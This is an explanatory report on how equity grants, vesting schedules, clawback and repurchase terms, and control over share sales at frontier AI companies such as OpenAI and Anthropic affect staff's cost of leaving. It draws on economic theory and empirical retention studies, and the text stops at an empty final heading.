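# Equity, vesting and clawback terms as levers over frontier AI staff

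## How AI companies pay staff in shares

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable AI systems. They pay their staff partly in salary and largely in equity, which is a stake in the company. The stake may be shares or a contractual claim whose value rises and falls with the company's. New employees normally earn it in instalments over several years, a process called vesting. Young companies use this arrangement to save cash and to keep staff, since an employee with most of a grant still to vest has a reason to stay.

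Share grants at AI companies are now large enough to make it easier for employees to leave or give them a reason to stay. Fortune (2026) describes a wealth boom across the industry as employees cash in their grants. An engineer who has sold enough shares can resign with no other job to go to, while a colleague with an identical grant may stay because most of it has not vested or because the company has not yet allowed anyone to sell. Often both effects apply to the same person. The balance depends on how much of the grant has become cash when that person considers leaving, and how much the company can still withhold or take back.

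This is relevant to proposals for a classified national AI project, in which a government would gather leading researchers to work in secret. Staff who can afford not to work can refuse to join, but refusing may be harder for those whose wealth still depends on their employer's consent, at least if the employer takes part.

### From offer letter to cash

An offer letter states how many shares or units the employee will receive, or a dollar amount that the company will convert into units, and the schedule on which the employee earns them, known as vesting. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed staff units, contains a schedule typical of American start-ups. Nothing vested until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant did, and the rest vested in equal monthly portions over the next three years. The first-year wait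 is called the cliff, and someone who resigned after eleven months left with none of the grant.

A company can shorten the cliff or drop it. OpenAI had dropped its cliff by December 2025, which Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, attributed to competition for scarce engineers. The old cliff was a year according to Walker's headline, but six months according to Built In, a site about technology employers. If Built In is right, OpenAI had already halved the period in its 2023 terms. Either way, a recruit who dislikes the company can now leave early and keep some equity.

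Once a four-year grant has fully vested, it no longer gives an employee a reason to stay, so companies make refresh grants, which are new awards to existing staff. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, each additional batch of units vested on its own schedule, so a long-serving employee could own all of the oldest batch and none of the newest.

In the United States, an employee generally owes income tax on shares when the company hands them over, based on their value that day, much as if they were wages. Any later rise in the price is a capital gain, which the government taxes at a lower rate once the owner has held the shares for more than a year. Employees of a listed company can sell some of their shares to pay the tax, but those at a private company may have no buyer. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, notes that staff may owe the tax before they can sell anything. According to the IRS's *Equity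 (Stock)-Based Compensation Audit Technique Guide* (2024), a manual for US tax examiners, employees of some private companies can put off the income tax for up to five years, but only if the company has a written plan that covers at least 80% of its employees on the same terms.

### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If that price is $10 and the share is later worth $50, the holder can buy it for $10 and gain $40. If the share falls to $5, the option is worthless. The holder needs cash to buy the shares, and sometimes much more to pay the tax, because the gain on an ordinary option counts as wages at purchase. Statutory options avoid this if the employee keeps the shares long enough. Many plans give employees who leave only about three months to buy, so resigning can bring a large bill just as their salary stops.

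A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is simpler for the employee. The IRS classes RSUs as "unsecured, unfunded promises to pay cash or stock in the future", and one unit usually stands for one share. The employee pays nothing for the share, so the unit keeps some value even if the price drops. Until delivery, though, the employee has none of a shareholder's rights. Delivery is called settlement, and the law firm Cooley (2025) says RSUs are taxed at that point. One speaker in Bloomberg Government's *Security, RSUs Among Benefits With Compliance Risks*, who had worked with the team behind an IRS memo on the subject, said that for income tax "vesting is not a tax event". People often name vesting as the trigger instead, since vesting and settlement tend to happen close together.

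For some years, OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of options or RSUs. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes PPUs as essentially rights to future profits. OpenAI used them because it had set up a business that capped returns for both investors and employees and passed anything above the cap to a nonprofit. In its announcement, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, OpenAI said this structure would let it attract employees with "startup-like equity".

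OpenAI's 2023 PPU agreement opens with a warning that the company might never make a profit and had no duty to distribute one. Staff could still make money by selling their units to investors who expected profits. They paid nothing for the units, and the gain on a sale typically counted as a capital gain, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide from the wealth adviser Aspiriant. OpenAI has since converted PPUs into common stock and often makes newer grants as RSUs. The caps are also gone, and employees hold regular equity, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. PPUs still matter here because their contract gave OpenAI unusually wide powers over people who left.

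### Who may sell, and when

Vested equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash. The shares don't trade on an exchange, and the company normally controls who may buy them. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement, a holder could not transfer any equity without the company's prior consent.

Staff usually sell their shares through a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company buy them at a set price. OpenAI's management decided how many units staff could sell, when, at what price, and which holders could take part. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, reported the rules of one such sale. Holders who had received their units more than two years earlier could each sell up to $10 million of vested equity at $210 a share. If sellers offered more than the buyer wanted, current employees had priority, and former employees were assured of selling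 only $2 million each.

Once a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can sell their shares to the public instead of only to buyers the company chose, though rarely without limits on the first day. They and other insiders usually agree to a lockup, a promise not to sell for a set time, most often 180 days. According to sample prospectus wording from Cooley, shares that staff received before the listing also remain "restricted securities" under American law, and can be sold publicly only if the sale is registered or qualifies for an exemption. Even after the lockup, insider-trading law bars anyone with important unpublished information from trading, so many companies limit staff sales to short windows in the year. Anthropic considered tighter rules before it listed. AskFuzz, a news-summary site, describes a plan to treat the whole workforce as potential insiders and to use preset trading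 plans, which let employees sell outside the windows but limit their say over the timing and size of sales.

Of the two best-known companies, only Anthropic is publicly traded. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Negi (2026) in *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table*. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects OpenAI to list in 2027.

### Double-trigger vesting

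When a private company delivers shares under an ordinary RSU, the employee owes tax but has no market in which to sell shares to pay it. Double-trigger vesting avoids this problem by adding a second condition. The employee must serve the required time, and the company must also go through a liquidity event, such as a listing or a sale of the whole business (Goodwin, 2023). Until both have happened, the company delivers no shares and no tax is due. The service period is typically three to four years, according to Baker McKenzie.

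Someone who has worked the full four years at a private company may call their units "vested", meaning that no more service is required, yet own no shares. A tender offer typically doesn't count as the liquidity event the units also require, according to Carta's *Single-trigger vs. double-trigger RSU*. If the company is still private when the units' term ends, they lapse, however long the employee has served. The company can prevent this by waiving the liquidity condition and issuing the shares, but the tax problem then returns. Goodwin's *What Primary Mitigation Strategies Exist for Companies with Double-Vest RSUs* (2023) lists this waiver as its first remedy.

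Many plans let a former employee keep the units that have met the time condition and wait for the listing. Others have a "must be present to win" clause, under which only people still employed on the day of the listing or sale receive anything. Carta points out that an employee who leaves earlier loses the whole award, including units that have met the time condition.

When a company lists, years of accumulated units vest at once. Savant Wealth's *Double-trigger vesting helps fuel unicorn growth* observes that long-serving staff have by then met most or all of the time condition. They receive their shares and owe tax on them at the same time, then have to hold whatever shares remain after tax until the lockup ends.

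### Four points of pressure

A company can put pressure on an employee through unvested equity, vested equity that it may cancel or buy back, its control over equity sales, and cash bonuses that it can reclaim. A hypothetical grant, ignoring tax, illustrates all four. A private company gives an engineer 4,800 units on the vesting schedule in OpenAI's 2023 agreement, with service as the only condition. Each unit is worth $100 at the start and $300 by month 30.

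| Months since grant | Price per unit | Units vested | Units unvested | Value of unvested units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $100 | 0 | 4,800 | $480,000 |
| 12 | $100 | 1,200 | 3,600 | $360,000 |
| 30 | $300 | 3,000 | 1,800 | $540,000 |
| 48 | $300 | 4,800 | 0 | $0 |

Employees across the industry normally forfeit their unvested units when they leave, and OpenAI's agreement cancelled them automatically. Our engineer would lose $540,000 by resigning at month 30, which is more than the entire grant was worth on the first day, even though well over half of the units would have vested. If the share price rises fast, the sum at stake can grow even as the number of unvested units shrinks. A rival AI company may cover the loss with its own grant, but a university or charity probably will not.

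At most companies, a leaver would keep the 3,000 vested units, worth $900,000. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, a leaver had 60 days to sign a general release giving up legal claims against the company. Those who did not sign had their vested units cut to zero and had to return some past distributions. OpenAI (2024) repeated the deadline in its letter to departing staff, and the accompanying papers caused a public dispute. The company could also remove a holder and cancel their units if it judged, in good faith, that their continued membership was materially harmful to its interests. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

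A repurchase right is milder. OpenAI could redeem a leaver's units for cash at fair market value whenever it chose. Our engineer would then receive the full $900,000 but miss any later rise in the price, which at a fast-growing company might be most of the units' eventual value.

Control over share sales gives a company leverage even over staff whose vested equity is not under threat. Suppose the company holds a tender offer in month 30 and the engineer sells 1,000 units for $300,000. The engineer could live on that money for a good while, and no later decision about the remaining units would affect it. If the engineer had resigned a month earlier, the company could have excluded them from the offer, and the same 1,000 units might have gone unsold for years. Goldman notes that OpenAI's earlier tender offers made it harder for former staff to sell and penalised those who had joined competitors.

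Many employers also pay cash bonuses, either on signing or later to keep someone, and require employees to repay them if they resign within a year or two. If the engineer received $60,000 in month 24 on a promise to stay for twelve months, and left in month 30, they would have to repay up to that amount. The sum is small next to the equity, but the engineer may already have spent it on a house deposit.

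The cost of leaving is everything of financial value that the engineer would give up or put at risk, less whatever a new employer compensates for. After the tender offer in month 30, and without compensation from a new employer, the engineer would lose $600,000 in unvested units and bonus. If the company can cancel vested equity, the 2,000 vested units still unsold put another $600,000 at risk. The engineer has $300,000 in the bank to set against that. Under a double-trigger grant with a "must be present to win" clause, there would probably have been no sale and no cash, and resigning in month 30 would forfeit all 4,800 units, worth $1.44 million, as well as the bonus.

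## What theory predicts: the cost of leaving and the effect of wealth

The cost of leaving has several parts, and some grow while others shrink. For a resignation on a given date, the total cost C is

C = U + R − B + pV + L

where

- U is the expected value of the unvested shares: their number, times the price the employee expects when they vest, times the chance of still having the job by then.
- R is the expected value of the refresh grants that the employee would receive by staying.
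- B is what a new employer makes good, through a signing bonus or a grant of its own. A lower salary in the new job reduces B and can make it negative.
- V is the value of the vested shares that the employee still holds, and p is the chance of losing them by leaving.
- L is the loss that follows if the company keeps former staff out of share sales. If exclusion takes a fraction d off the value of each surviving share, L = d(1 − p)V.

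Employees can look up how many shares they hold, but they have to guess most of the rest. Their guess about p matters even if the company never cancels anything, because people respond to the risk they think they face.

Only the difference between leaving and staying counts towards L, because current staff at a private company cannot sell freely either. Finance theory gives a rough idea of its size. *Discounting Restricted Securities* cites two models by Longstaff that estimate the discount investors should demand on a share they cannot sell for about 70 days. For a share with 20% annual volatility, the models give discounts of 7.5% and 3.6%. The discount rises with volatility and the length of the wait, and a former employee of a young AI company may face both high volatility and a long wait. The article cautions that such predictions are hard to check against data.

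### One researcher at four dates

Suppose a researcher has a $2 million grant on the usual four-year schedule with a one-year cliff, and the share price stays flat. At the end of year four, the company makes $1 million refresh grants to people it wants to keep. The researcher, who looks no more than a year ahead, puts the chance of getting one at 60%. The company has some power to cancel vested shares, so p is 10%, and exclusion from share sales would reduce the value of any remaining shares by 20%. These figures are illustrative, and at most companies p would be close to zero.

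The costs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Months since grant | Unvested shares (U) | Refresh grant (R) | Risk to vested shares (pV) | Exclusion from sales (L) | Cost with no buyout | Cost if a rival replaces U and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 12 | 1,500 | 0 | 50 | 90 | 1,640 | 140 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 180 | 1,280 | 280 |
| 47 | 42 | 600 | 196 | 352 | 1,190 | 548 |

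Without a buyout, the cost of leaving falls by less than half over the four years. Almost all the original grant has vested by month 47, but leaving would still mean giving up the prospect of a refresh grant and risking the vested shares. At a company that never cancels vested shares and lets former staff sell on equal terms, the final cost would be $642,000, or $42,000 if there were also no refresh grant.

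The $2 million at month 5 overstates the pressure to stay. Those shares are pay for 48 months of work, of which the researcher has done only five. A rival would have to offer something similar to anyone it hired for four years, so replacing the grant costs it little more than ordinary recruitment. If the rival replaces only U and R, the cost of leaving starts at zero and grows with service, because the researcher builds up vested shares that the old employer can still threaten.

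Because of the first-year cliff, waiting from month 11 to month 12 is worth $500,000 to the researcher. That is a good reason to delay resigning but not to stay once the shares have vested, so theory predicts a cluster of departures just after the cliff. Monthly vesting has a similar but much weaker effect, since only about $42,000 in shares vests each further month.

### When the share price rises fivefold

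Suppose the share price rises fivefold in month 24. The researcher's $1 million of vested shares and $1 million of unvested shares become $5 million of each, and the cost of leaving rises from $1.28 million to $6.4 million. If the company then lets the researcher sell $4 million of the vested shares, the cost drops to $5.28 million, because the shares already sold are out of the company's reach. The researcher now has $4 million in cash, before tax, and also has more to lose by resigning than at any time before the price rose.

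The researcher has also become more expensive to poach. A rival might give recruits $2 million in shares over four years, or $500,000 a year. The researcher's old grant fixed the number of shares when they were cheap, so it now pays $2.5 million a year until month 48. The researcher would be $2 million a year worse off until then on the rival's usual terms.

A crash in the share price weakens both effects. If the price fell to a fifth of its original level instead, the vested and unvested holdings would each be worth $200,000. The researcher would give up less by resigning, but would also have less money to live on afterwards.

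### What the lost money is worth to the person losing it

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. In one common version, logarithmic utility, satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of wealth. Every doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of satisfaction, 0.69, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $20 million to $40 million.

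Suppose utility is the logarithm of wealth, and two employees would each forfeit $4 million by leaving. The first has $1 million of other wealth, so leaving would reduce the total from $5 million to $1 million, a utility loss of ln(5/1) = 1.61. The second has $30 million of other wealth and would lose ln(34/30) = 0.13, about one-thirteenth as much. Suppose also that both want to leave so that they can criticise the company, and each values that freedom as much as a 65% increase in wealth, which is a utility gain of about 0.5. Only the second would leave, because the gain exceeds the second employee's loss but not the first's.

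On this measure, the boom makes the loss from resigning feel only slightly larger, even though the sum at stake rises fivefold, because the wealth the researcher would keep also grows. Suppose the researcher at month 24 has $200,000 in savings and is free to sell the vested shares, and ignore tax and the chance of cancellation. Before the boom, resigning means having $1.2 million instead of $2.2 million, a loss of 0.61. Afterwards, it means having $5.2 million instead of $10.2 million, a loss of 0.67.

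The boom does make it much easier to give up money that has not risen with the share price, especially salary. Forgoing $500,000 of salary would have been a loss of 0.35 for the researcher before the boom and is a loss of 0.09 after it. By this calculation, new wealth does far more to free people from needing a job than to make them willing to give up unvested shares. If the company blocks share sales, the researcher has only the $200,000 to live on, so the boom increases what they would lose by leaving without giving them more to live on.

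Logarithmic utility may understate how much wealth matters. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra money declines as a person gets richer, and logarithmic utility sets it at 1. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) treats 2.5 as a rough lower bound for the average person, but uses 1 to allow for the chance that share-based pay attracts people who mind risk less. At 2.5, forfeiting $4 million hurts the employee with $1 million about 870 times as much as it hurts the one with $30 million.

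Leaving out future earnings biases the comparison in the other direction. Researchers with scarce skills can expect to keep earning well. If those future earnings are worth $5 million to each of the two employees, their losses become ln(10/6) = 0.51 and ln(39/35) = 0.11, a ratio of less than five to one. A young researcher may therefore be freer to leave than their savings suggest, unless they expect AI to take over their work soon.

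Logarithmic utility is most misleading for people who plan to give their money away. A charity that distributes malaria nets does roughly as much good with its second million dollars as with its first, at least until it runs short of places to send nets. For such a donor, forfeiting $4 million means $4 million less for the cause, whether they have $1 million or $30 million left. Being rich removes the fear of hardship but barely reduces how much the forfeiture matters to them. They may still resign if they think what they could do or say outside the company is worth more than the donation.

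The smooth curve also leaves out thresholds. An employee who needs $3 million to retire may care a great deal about the shares that would get them to that sum, and much less about any beyond it.

### Why companies defer pay

The incentive to work harder explains little of why large companies pay employees below the top in shares. Chang (2001), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a new MBA who creates $1 million of shareholder value at a multibillion-dollar company and might gain less than a dollar through stock options.

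Oyer and Schaefer tested the incentive explanation on 216 companies that made most of their staff eligible for options. At the largest company they describe in detail, middle managers received options worth about three years' salary. To justify these grants as an incentive, each manager would have had to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost the manager about two cents. They thought a company would very likely have a cheaper way to get so much from so little effort. They concluded that broad option plans have more to do with who joins and who stays than with motivating effort.

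An older account treats deferred pay as a kind of bond. *Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Oyer, 2007) describes Lazear's 1979 argument that a firm can pay people less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later. Employees then work well and avoid dismissal to collect the later reward. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1988) uses the term "trust fund" for what a worker would lose if dismissed for shirking. It shows that pay rising with service is an imperfect substitute for a bond that the worker posts on joining.

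A share grant that vests in equal instalments does not have this shape at first, but a sharp rise in the share price can give it one. A researcher who collects $2.5 million a year in shares, when a new recruit would get $500,000, is in much the same position as Lazear's well-paid older worker. Lazear was concerned with shirking, but under ordinary grant terms an employee dismissed for refusing an assignment or talking to a journalist would also lose their unvested shares, unless the law protects them.

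Deferred pay also depends on trust, because an employer can gain in the short run by breaking its promise. Lazear and Oyer note that a Wall Street firm could save money by announcing that nobody had earned a bonus that year, but would then struggle to motivate its staff. An AI company that cancelled one critic's vested shares would give every other employee a reason to value their own shares less. That puts some limit on how often a company will cancel shares, though the threat may work even if it is rarely carried out.

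Lazear's scheme depends on employees caring about money they will receive years from now. Some AI researchers may not, if they expect AI to make most goods nearly free or to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the researcher at month 24 sees a 20% chance each year that money will stop mattering. The remaining $1 million, which vests over two years, is then worth about $810,000 to them. Even at 50% a year, it is worth more than half the full amount because the wait is so short. Vesting schedules of a few years therefore still give people who expect drastic change much of the usual incentive to stay.

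The same expectation can also make researchers more reluctant to forfeit their shares. Those who think AI will soon do most paid work, including their own, may see equity in an AI company as their last chance to build up savings.

### Outside offers and rivals' buyouts

Companies could also retain staff with cash they forfeit on leaving, which would not expose employees to swings in the share price. Oyer (2002), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, gives a reason to use shares anyway. Adjusting pay is costly, and when an industry does well, its companies' share prices tend to rise along with outside offers to their staff. Shares therefore automatically raise an employee's deferred pay at about the time rivals offer more.

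Oyer and Schaefer illustrate this with a choice between $100,000 in deferred cash and options of the same value. In a tight labour market, the cash may no longer be enough to keep the employee, but the options will probably have gained value. In a slump the options lose value, which saves the company money when other employers are offering less. At the median company in their calculations, a middle manager who left would have forfeited options worth about $71,000 after good news for the industry and $15,600 after bad news. The value of restricted stock units would vary less between the two cases.

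In a separate random sample of listed American companies, Oyer and Schaefer found that broad option plans were more common in industries with volatile share prices. Once they accounted for this, the volatility of the individual company made no significant difference. That fits the theory, because shares can track outside offers only if the whole industry moves together.

Frontier AI companies seem to fit this account well, since they compete for the same researchers and news about AI tends to affect all of them. But Oyer told Chang that his argument has "nothing to say about startups", where options are strong incentives in themselves. The largest AI companies are probably too big for that exception to apply to most of their staff, though a few leading researchers may still be able to move the company's value on their own. The mechanism also fails when one company's shares stand still while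 its rivals' shares soar. Outside offers then rise but the value of its staff's unvested equity does not, so a rival can buy them out cheaply.

How much a new employer will pay depends on whether the person's skills are useful there. *Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007), a separate survey of the field, gives the example of Silicon Valley, where programming skills were once often specific to one company and mobility rose as more firms could use them. Someone who knows how to train very large AI models is valuable to a handful of companies, which can afford to replace lost equity. For a move to a university or a charity, B would be near zero, or negative after a pay cut.

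Share-based pay therefore gives people a stronger reason to stay in the industry than to stay at any one company. Pay outside the industry, such as a university salary, does not rise with AI share prices, so in a boom the equity meant to keep pace with rivals' offers far exceeds what a university can pay.

A buyout usually has its own vesting schedule. Suppose a rival replaces the researcher's $5 million of unvested shares with a $5 million grant that vests over four years with a one-year cliff. On the first day in the new job, the researcher would again lose $5 million by resigning, and must wait four years instead of two to earn all of it. If the rival paid in cash or in shares that vest at once, the researcher could leave without losing any of it, but the buyout would then give them no reason to stay.

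### Optimists and believers

Oyer and Schaefer's other explanation is that share-based pay attracts optimists. People who are more optimistic about the share price than investors are will value shares at more than the company could sell them for, so the company can pay them less overall. In Oyer and Schaefer's calculations, a fairly risk-tolerant employee who expected the price to rise 25% a year would prefer salary plus options to a cash salary that cost the company the same amount at 205 of the 216 companies. An employee who expected 10% would take the cash at three of the four companies they describe in detail. Bergman and Jenter (2005), in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, likewise found that companies use broad option plans when staff are likely to be too optimistic about the stock.

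If AI companies attract optimists in this way, market prices understate the cost of leaving for many of their staff. At month 24, before the boom, the researcher has unvested shares worth $1 million at the current price, which vest over the next two years. Someone who expects the price to grow 25% a year would value them at about $1.26 million.

Employees can believe in a company's mission without being optimistic about its shares, though the two often go together. Lazear and Shaw report that high-quality scientists often accept lower pay to work on good projects. The evidence comes from Stern's survey of scientists' job offers, and Lazear and Oyer warn that its estimates are imprecise because the sample was small and people misremember offers. If the finding holds for AI researchers, a company whose mission appeals to them needs less money to keep them, but it has only that smaller sum to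 hold them with if they lose faith in the mission.

Strict terms may even speed up that loss of faith. Lazear and Oyer describe a model by Bénabou and Tirole in which an employer knows more than its staff about how attractive the work is, so staff treat the contract it offers as evidence. Under certain conditions, stronger financial incentives then make people less willing to do the job. A recruit who finds a severe cancellation clause in a grant might similarly conclude that the company expects people to want to leave.

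A researcher who resigns because the company's systems are becoming too powerful too quickly may, for the same reason, expect its share price to rise sharply. That researcher would expect to give up more by leaving than a colleague with an identical grant who leaves because they think the company is overrated.

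## What studies of other firms and of sudden wealth found

Testing whether unvested equity keeps people in their jobs is hard because companies choose who receives it. A board may make its largest grants to the people it most fears losing. If those people then leave about as often as everyone else, the grants will seem useless even if they worked. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) noted in a draft paper that earlier studies of executives had found no link between unvested equity and departures. The most convincing studies use events that changed people's equity or wealth regardless of whether they planned to stay, such as an accounting deadline, a dip in the stock market or a lottery draw.

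### Executives whose options vested early

In December 2004, American accounting standard-setters adopted FAS 123-R, a rule that required companies to record stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the charge on these older options by vesting them immediately, and 723 did so for their executives. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) used the episode to study what executives do when leaving suddenly costs them less. On average, chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner than planned. A chief executive who left could keep another $0.8 million, about as much as they received in equity each year.

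Some boards might have vested options early as a parting gift to an executive who was already leaving. To rule this out, the three economists used the month each company's financial year ended. Companies whose years ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose years ended between January and May could wait until 2006. The companies had set these dates long before, for reasons unrelated to who might resign. Departures rose first at the companies that vested options in 2005, and a year later at those that did so in 2006.

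Jochem and colleagues estimated that increasing the share of options vested early by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ, raised the yearly rate of voluntary departures among chief executives from 5% to 21.2%. In a wider group of top executives, it raised the rate of departures of all kinds from 8.8% to 21.3%. Chief executives were more likely to leave if their options would otherwise have taken a long time to vest or had gained more value. In the draft, departures also rose among chief executives under 55, who were unlikely to be retiring. They did not rise among outside directors, who held little unvested equity.

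The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In the draft, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, a simple comparison of companies that did and did not vest options early gave an increase of 1.7 percentage points in chief executives' departures. The method based on financial years gave 13.1 points. Jochem and colleagues explain that this larger estimate applies only to companies that vested options early because of the deadline. It would also imply that 42% of chief executives left within a year at a company that vested a third of its options early, the average share. Their graph of actual departures at such companies shows the rate more than doubling but staying far below 42%. A rough doubling is the safer estimate to apply elsewhere.

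Boards seem to have been slow to see the danger. On average, according to the draft, they did not top up their executives' unvested equity after vesting the old options. Companies that then lost an executive raised the remaining executives' pay by 11% relative to companies that lost nobody. Investors also thought the departures costly. Share prices fell by 1.5% around the announcement that a chief executive was leaving, an average loss of $29 million in company value.

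### Ordinary staff tend to wait, then leave

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, used data on individual workplaces to study companies that granted options to a broad range of staff. These options typically vest after three years. Annual turnover fell by about 2% of the workforce in the year of a large grant and in each of the next two years. In their example, a company normally loses 20% of its staff a year and grants options to half its workforce. If the whole effect comes from the option holders, their departure rate falls from 20% to 16%.

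In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to reverse 87% of the earlier reduction. In the same example, about 30% of the option holders would leave that year. Over the four years, the company would lose almost as many people as if it had never granted the options.

The economists had good reason to think that the options caused this pattern. Turnover fell only when the stock market had done well since the grant, which made the unvested options valuable. A rising market alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because it also tends to bring more job offers, which would normally increase departures. But the data covered whole workplaces, so the economists could not tell whether the people who left in year four were the ones whose options had just vested.

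*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses records of individual employees, whose vesting dates fell partly by chance. Shortly after their options vested, employees quit at a rate 88% to 239% above normal, and the increase was larger when the options were worth more. Involuntary departures did not rise. Gong and colleagues calculate that vesting had delayed the additional departures by three to five months. Their method detects people who stay because a vesting date is near, so it is less informative about people who stay for years because of a large grant.

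Executives also wait for equity to vest before leaving. Angela Ahrendts, the head of the fashion company Burberry, announced in 2013 that she was leaving to run Apple's shops. She stayed almost another year, until an £8 million equity grant had vested.

These findings fit the prediction that departures cluster just after a cliff. They also suggest that a single grant mostly delays departures. Aldatmaz and colleagues note that some companies in their data made further large grants, which may have held down turnover in the fourth year. The reversal after a one-off grant could therefore be larger than 87%. An AI company that stopped making refresh grants might see several years of postponed resignations arrive together, though monthly vesting would spread them out.

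### What happened after companies listed

Going public lets staff sell their vested shares, but companies often do it soon after a breakthrough, when their research would probably have become more ordinary anyway. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, therefore compared technology companies that went public with others that applied in the same year but withdrew. The research drew on nearly 2,000 companies and nearly 40,000 patents, according to Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school. The companies had applied between 1985 and 2003.

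A company might also withdraw because its research was going badly. Bernstein dealt with this by using NASDAQ movements during the two months after each application. A falling market led many companies to withdraw, but two months of share prices should have had no other effect on their research over the next five years.

Bernstein found that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public. Even among those who stayed, patent quality fell 48%, measured by how often later patents cited their work. The companies produced about as many patents as before, hired many new inventors and bought other firms for their technology.

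New wealth is only one possible reason inventors leave after their firm goes public. Listing also exposes managers to pressure from shareholders, who may prefer safe projects that are easy to explain. Bernstein found that inventors were less likely to leave when the chief executive also chaired the board, which gives managers more protection from that pressure but should not affect the value of inventors' shares. Some inventors therefore probably left because the work had changed, and would have left even without the money.

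The result depends heavily on the method. In a draft, Bernstein (2011), a simple comparison found no difference in patent quality between companies that listed and companies that withdrew. The decline appeared only when the calculation included the NASDAQ movements. Of the companies that withdrew, 18% listed within five years, which would make the true effect of listing somewhat larger than the estimate. Patents are also an incomplete record of careers, since they show where an inventor works only when that person files one. An inventor who retired or took a job that produced no patents could disappear from the data.

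*IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2025) found that a successful listing increased departures of high-wage employees to start-ups. An earlier version, *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), used US Census records that link employees to employers and found no change in the rate at which staff left for established firms after a listing. An AI researcher who left for a start-up would probably stay in the industry.

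The economists have offered more than one explanation. *Going Entrepreneurial?* argues that many employees with stock grants became wealthier when their company listed and could better bear the risk of joining a start-up. This is close to the theoretical prediction that new wealth mainly frees people from needing a secure salary. Another abstract, for *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (2017), instead favours agency mechanisms, which are conflicts of interest between a company's managers and its owners. Both explanations could be partly right, and an employee who disliked the new management would find it easier to leave after becoming wealthier.

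### How the departure rates compare

Dividing each departure rate by the normal rate makes most of these results comparable. A value of 2 means people left twice as often as they otherwise would have. The figures for staff with broad grants come from an example in which a company loses 20% of its staff a year.

| Group | When | Departures relative to normal | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Year after early vesting | 4.2 | Jochem and colleagues |
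| Wider group of top executives | Year after early vesting | 2.4 | Jochem and colleagues |
| Staff with broad option grants | Each year before vesting | 0.8 | Aldatmaz and colleagues |
| Staff with broad option grants | Year after vesting | 1.5 | Aldatmaz and colleagues |
| Individual option owners | Shortly after vesting | 1.9 to 3.4 | Gong and colleagues |
| Inventors | After a listing | 1.2 | Andrews, on Bernstein |

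The two results for ordinary staff differ less than they appear to, because a spike in resignations may be brief. At a company that loses 20% of its staff a year, about 1.7% leave in a normal month. If that rate tripled for one month after vesting, only an extra 3.3% of the people whose options had vested would leave. The effect on executives is larger and lasts longer, even if the true figure is nearer 2 than 4.

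Listing increased departures by less than vesting did. One possible reason is that people who leave after a listing still lose their unvested equity.

### Wealth without any shares at stake

A lottery prize makes people richer without changing their job or what they would forfeit by leaving it. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied a large sample of Swedish lottery players, whose winnings were determined by chance. Winners earned modestly less afterwards. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was similar across ages, sexes and education levels.

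They used these results to model how a windfall affects lifetime earnings. In the model, for each extra dollar won, a person who wins at 20 earns about 17 cents less over their remaining working life, and a person who wins at 60 earns about 4 cents less. A 2013 draft by Cesarini and colleagues reports that some winners stopped working and others worked less, and that larger prizes had no disproportionate effect.

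American lottery winners reacted more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used government records to follow them before and after they won. Each extra dollar of unearned income in a given period reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents and the tax on those earnings by about 10 cents. That left the household with about 60 cents more, which it spent. Higher-income households cut their earnings by more, which makes this result especially relevant to well-paid researchers.

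The Swedish figure covers a lifetime and the American one a single period, and in practice they imply quite different falls in earnings. A researcher with a salary of $500,000 and $4 million after tax would receive $160,000 a year if the money yielded 4%. At the American rate, household earnings would fall by $80,000 a year, or 16% of the salary. At the Swedish rates, the researcher would earn between $160,000 and $680,000 less over a lifetime, or at most about 16 months of salary. Neither estimate suggests that $4 million makes a typical person stop working.

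A fortune of $20 million changes the American estimate far more than the Swedish one. The fortune would yield $800,000 a year, and on the American estimate the researcher's earnings would fall by $400,000, or 80% of the salary. Many people in that position would presumably stop work or take a much lower-paid job. At the highest Swedish rate, the researcher would give up just under seven years' salary over a whole career. Both estimates assume that each extra dollar has the same effect however rich a person becomes, which no study of ordinary prizes can establish for fortunes of this size.

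### Stopping work and changing employer

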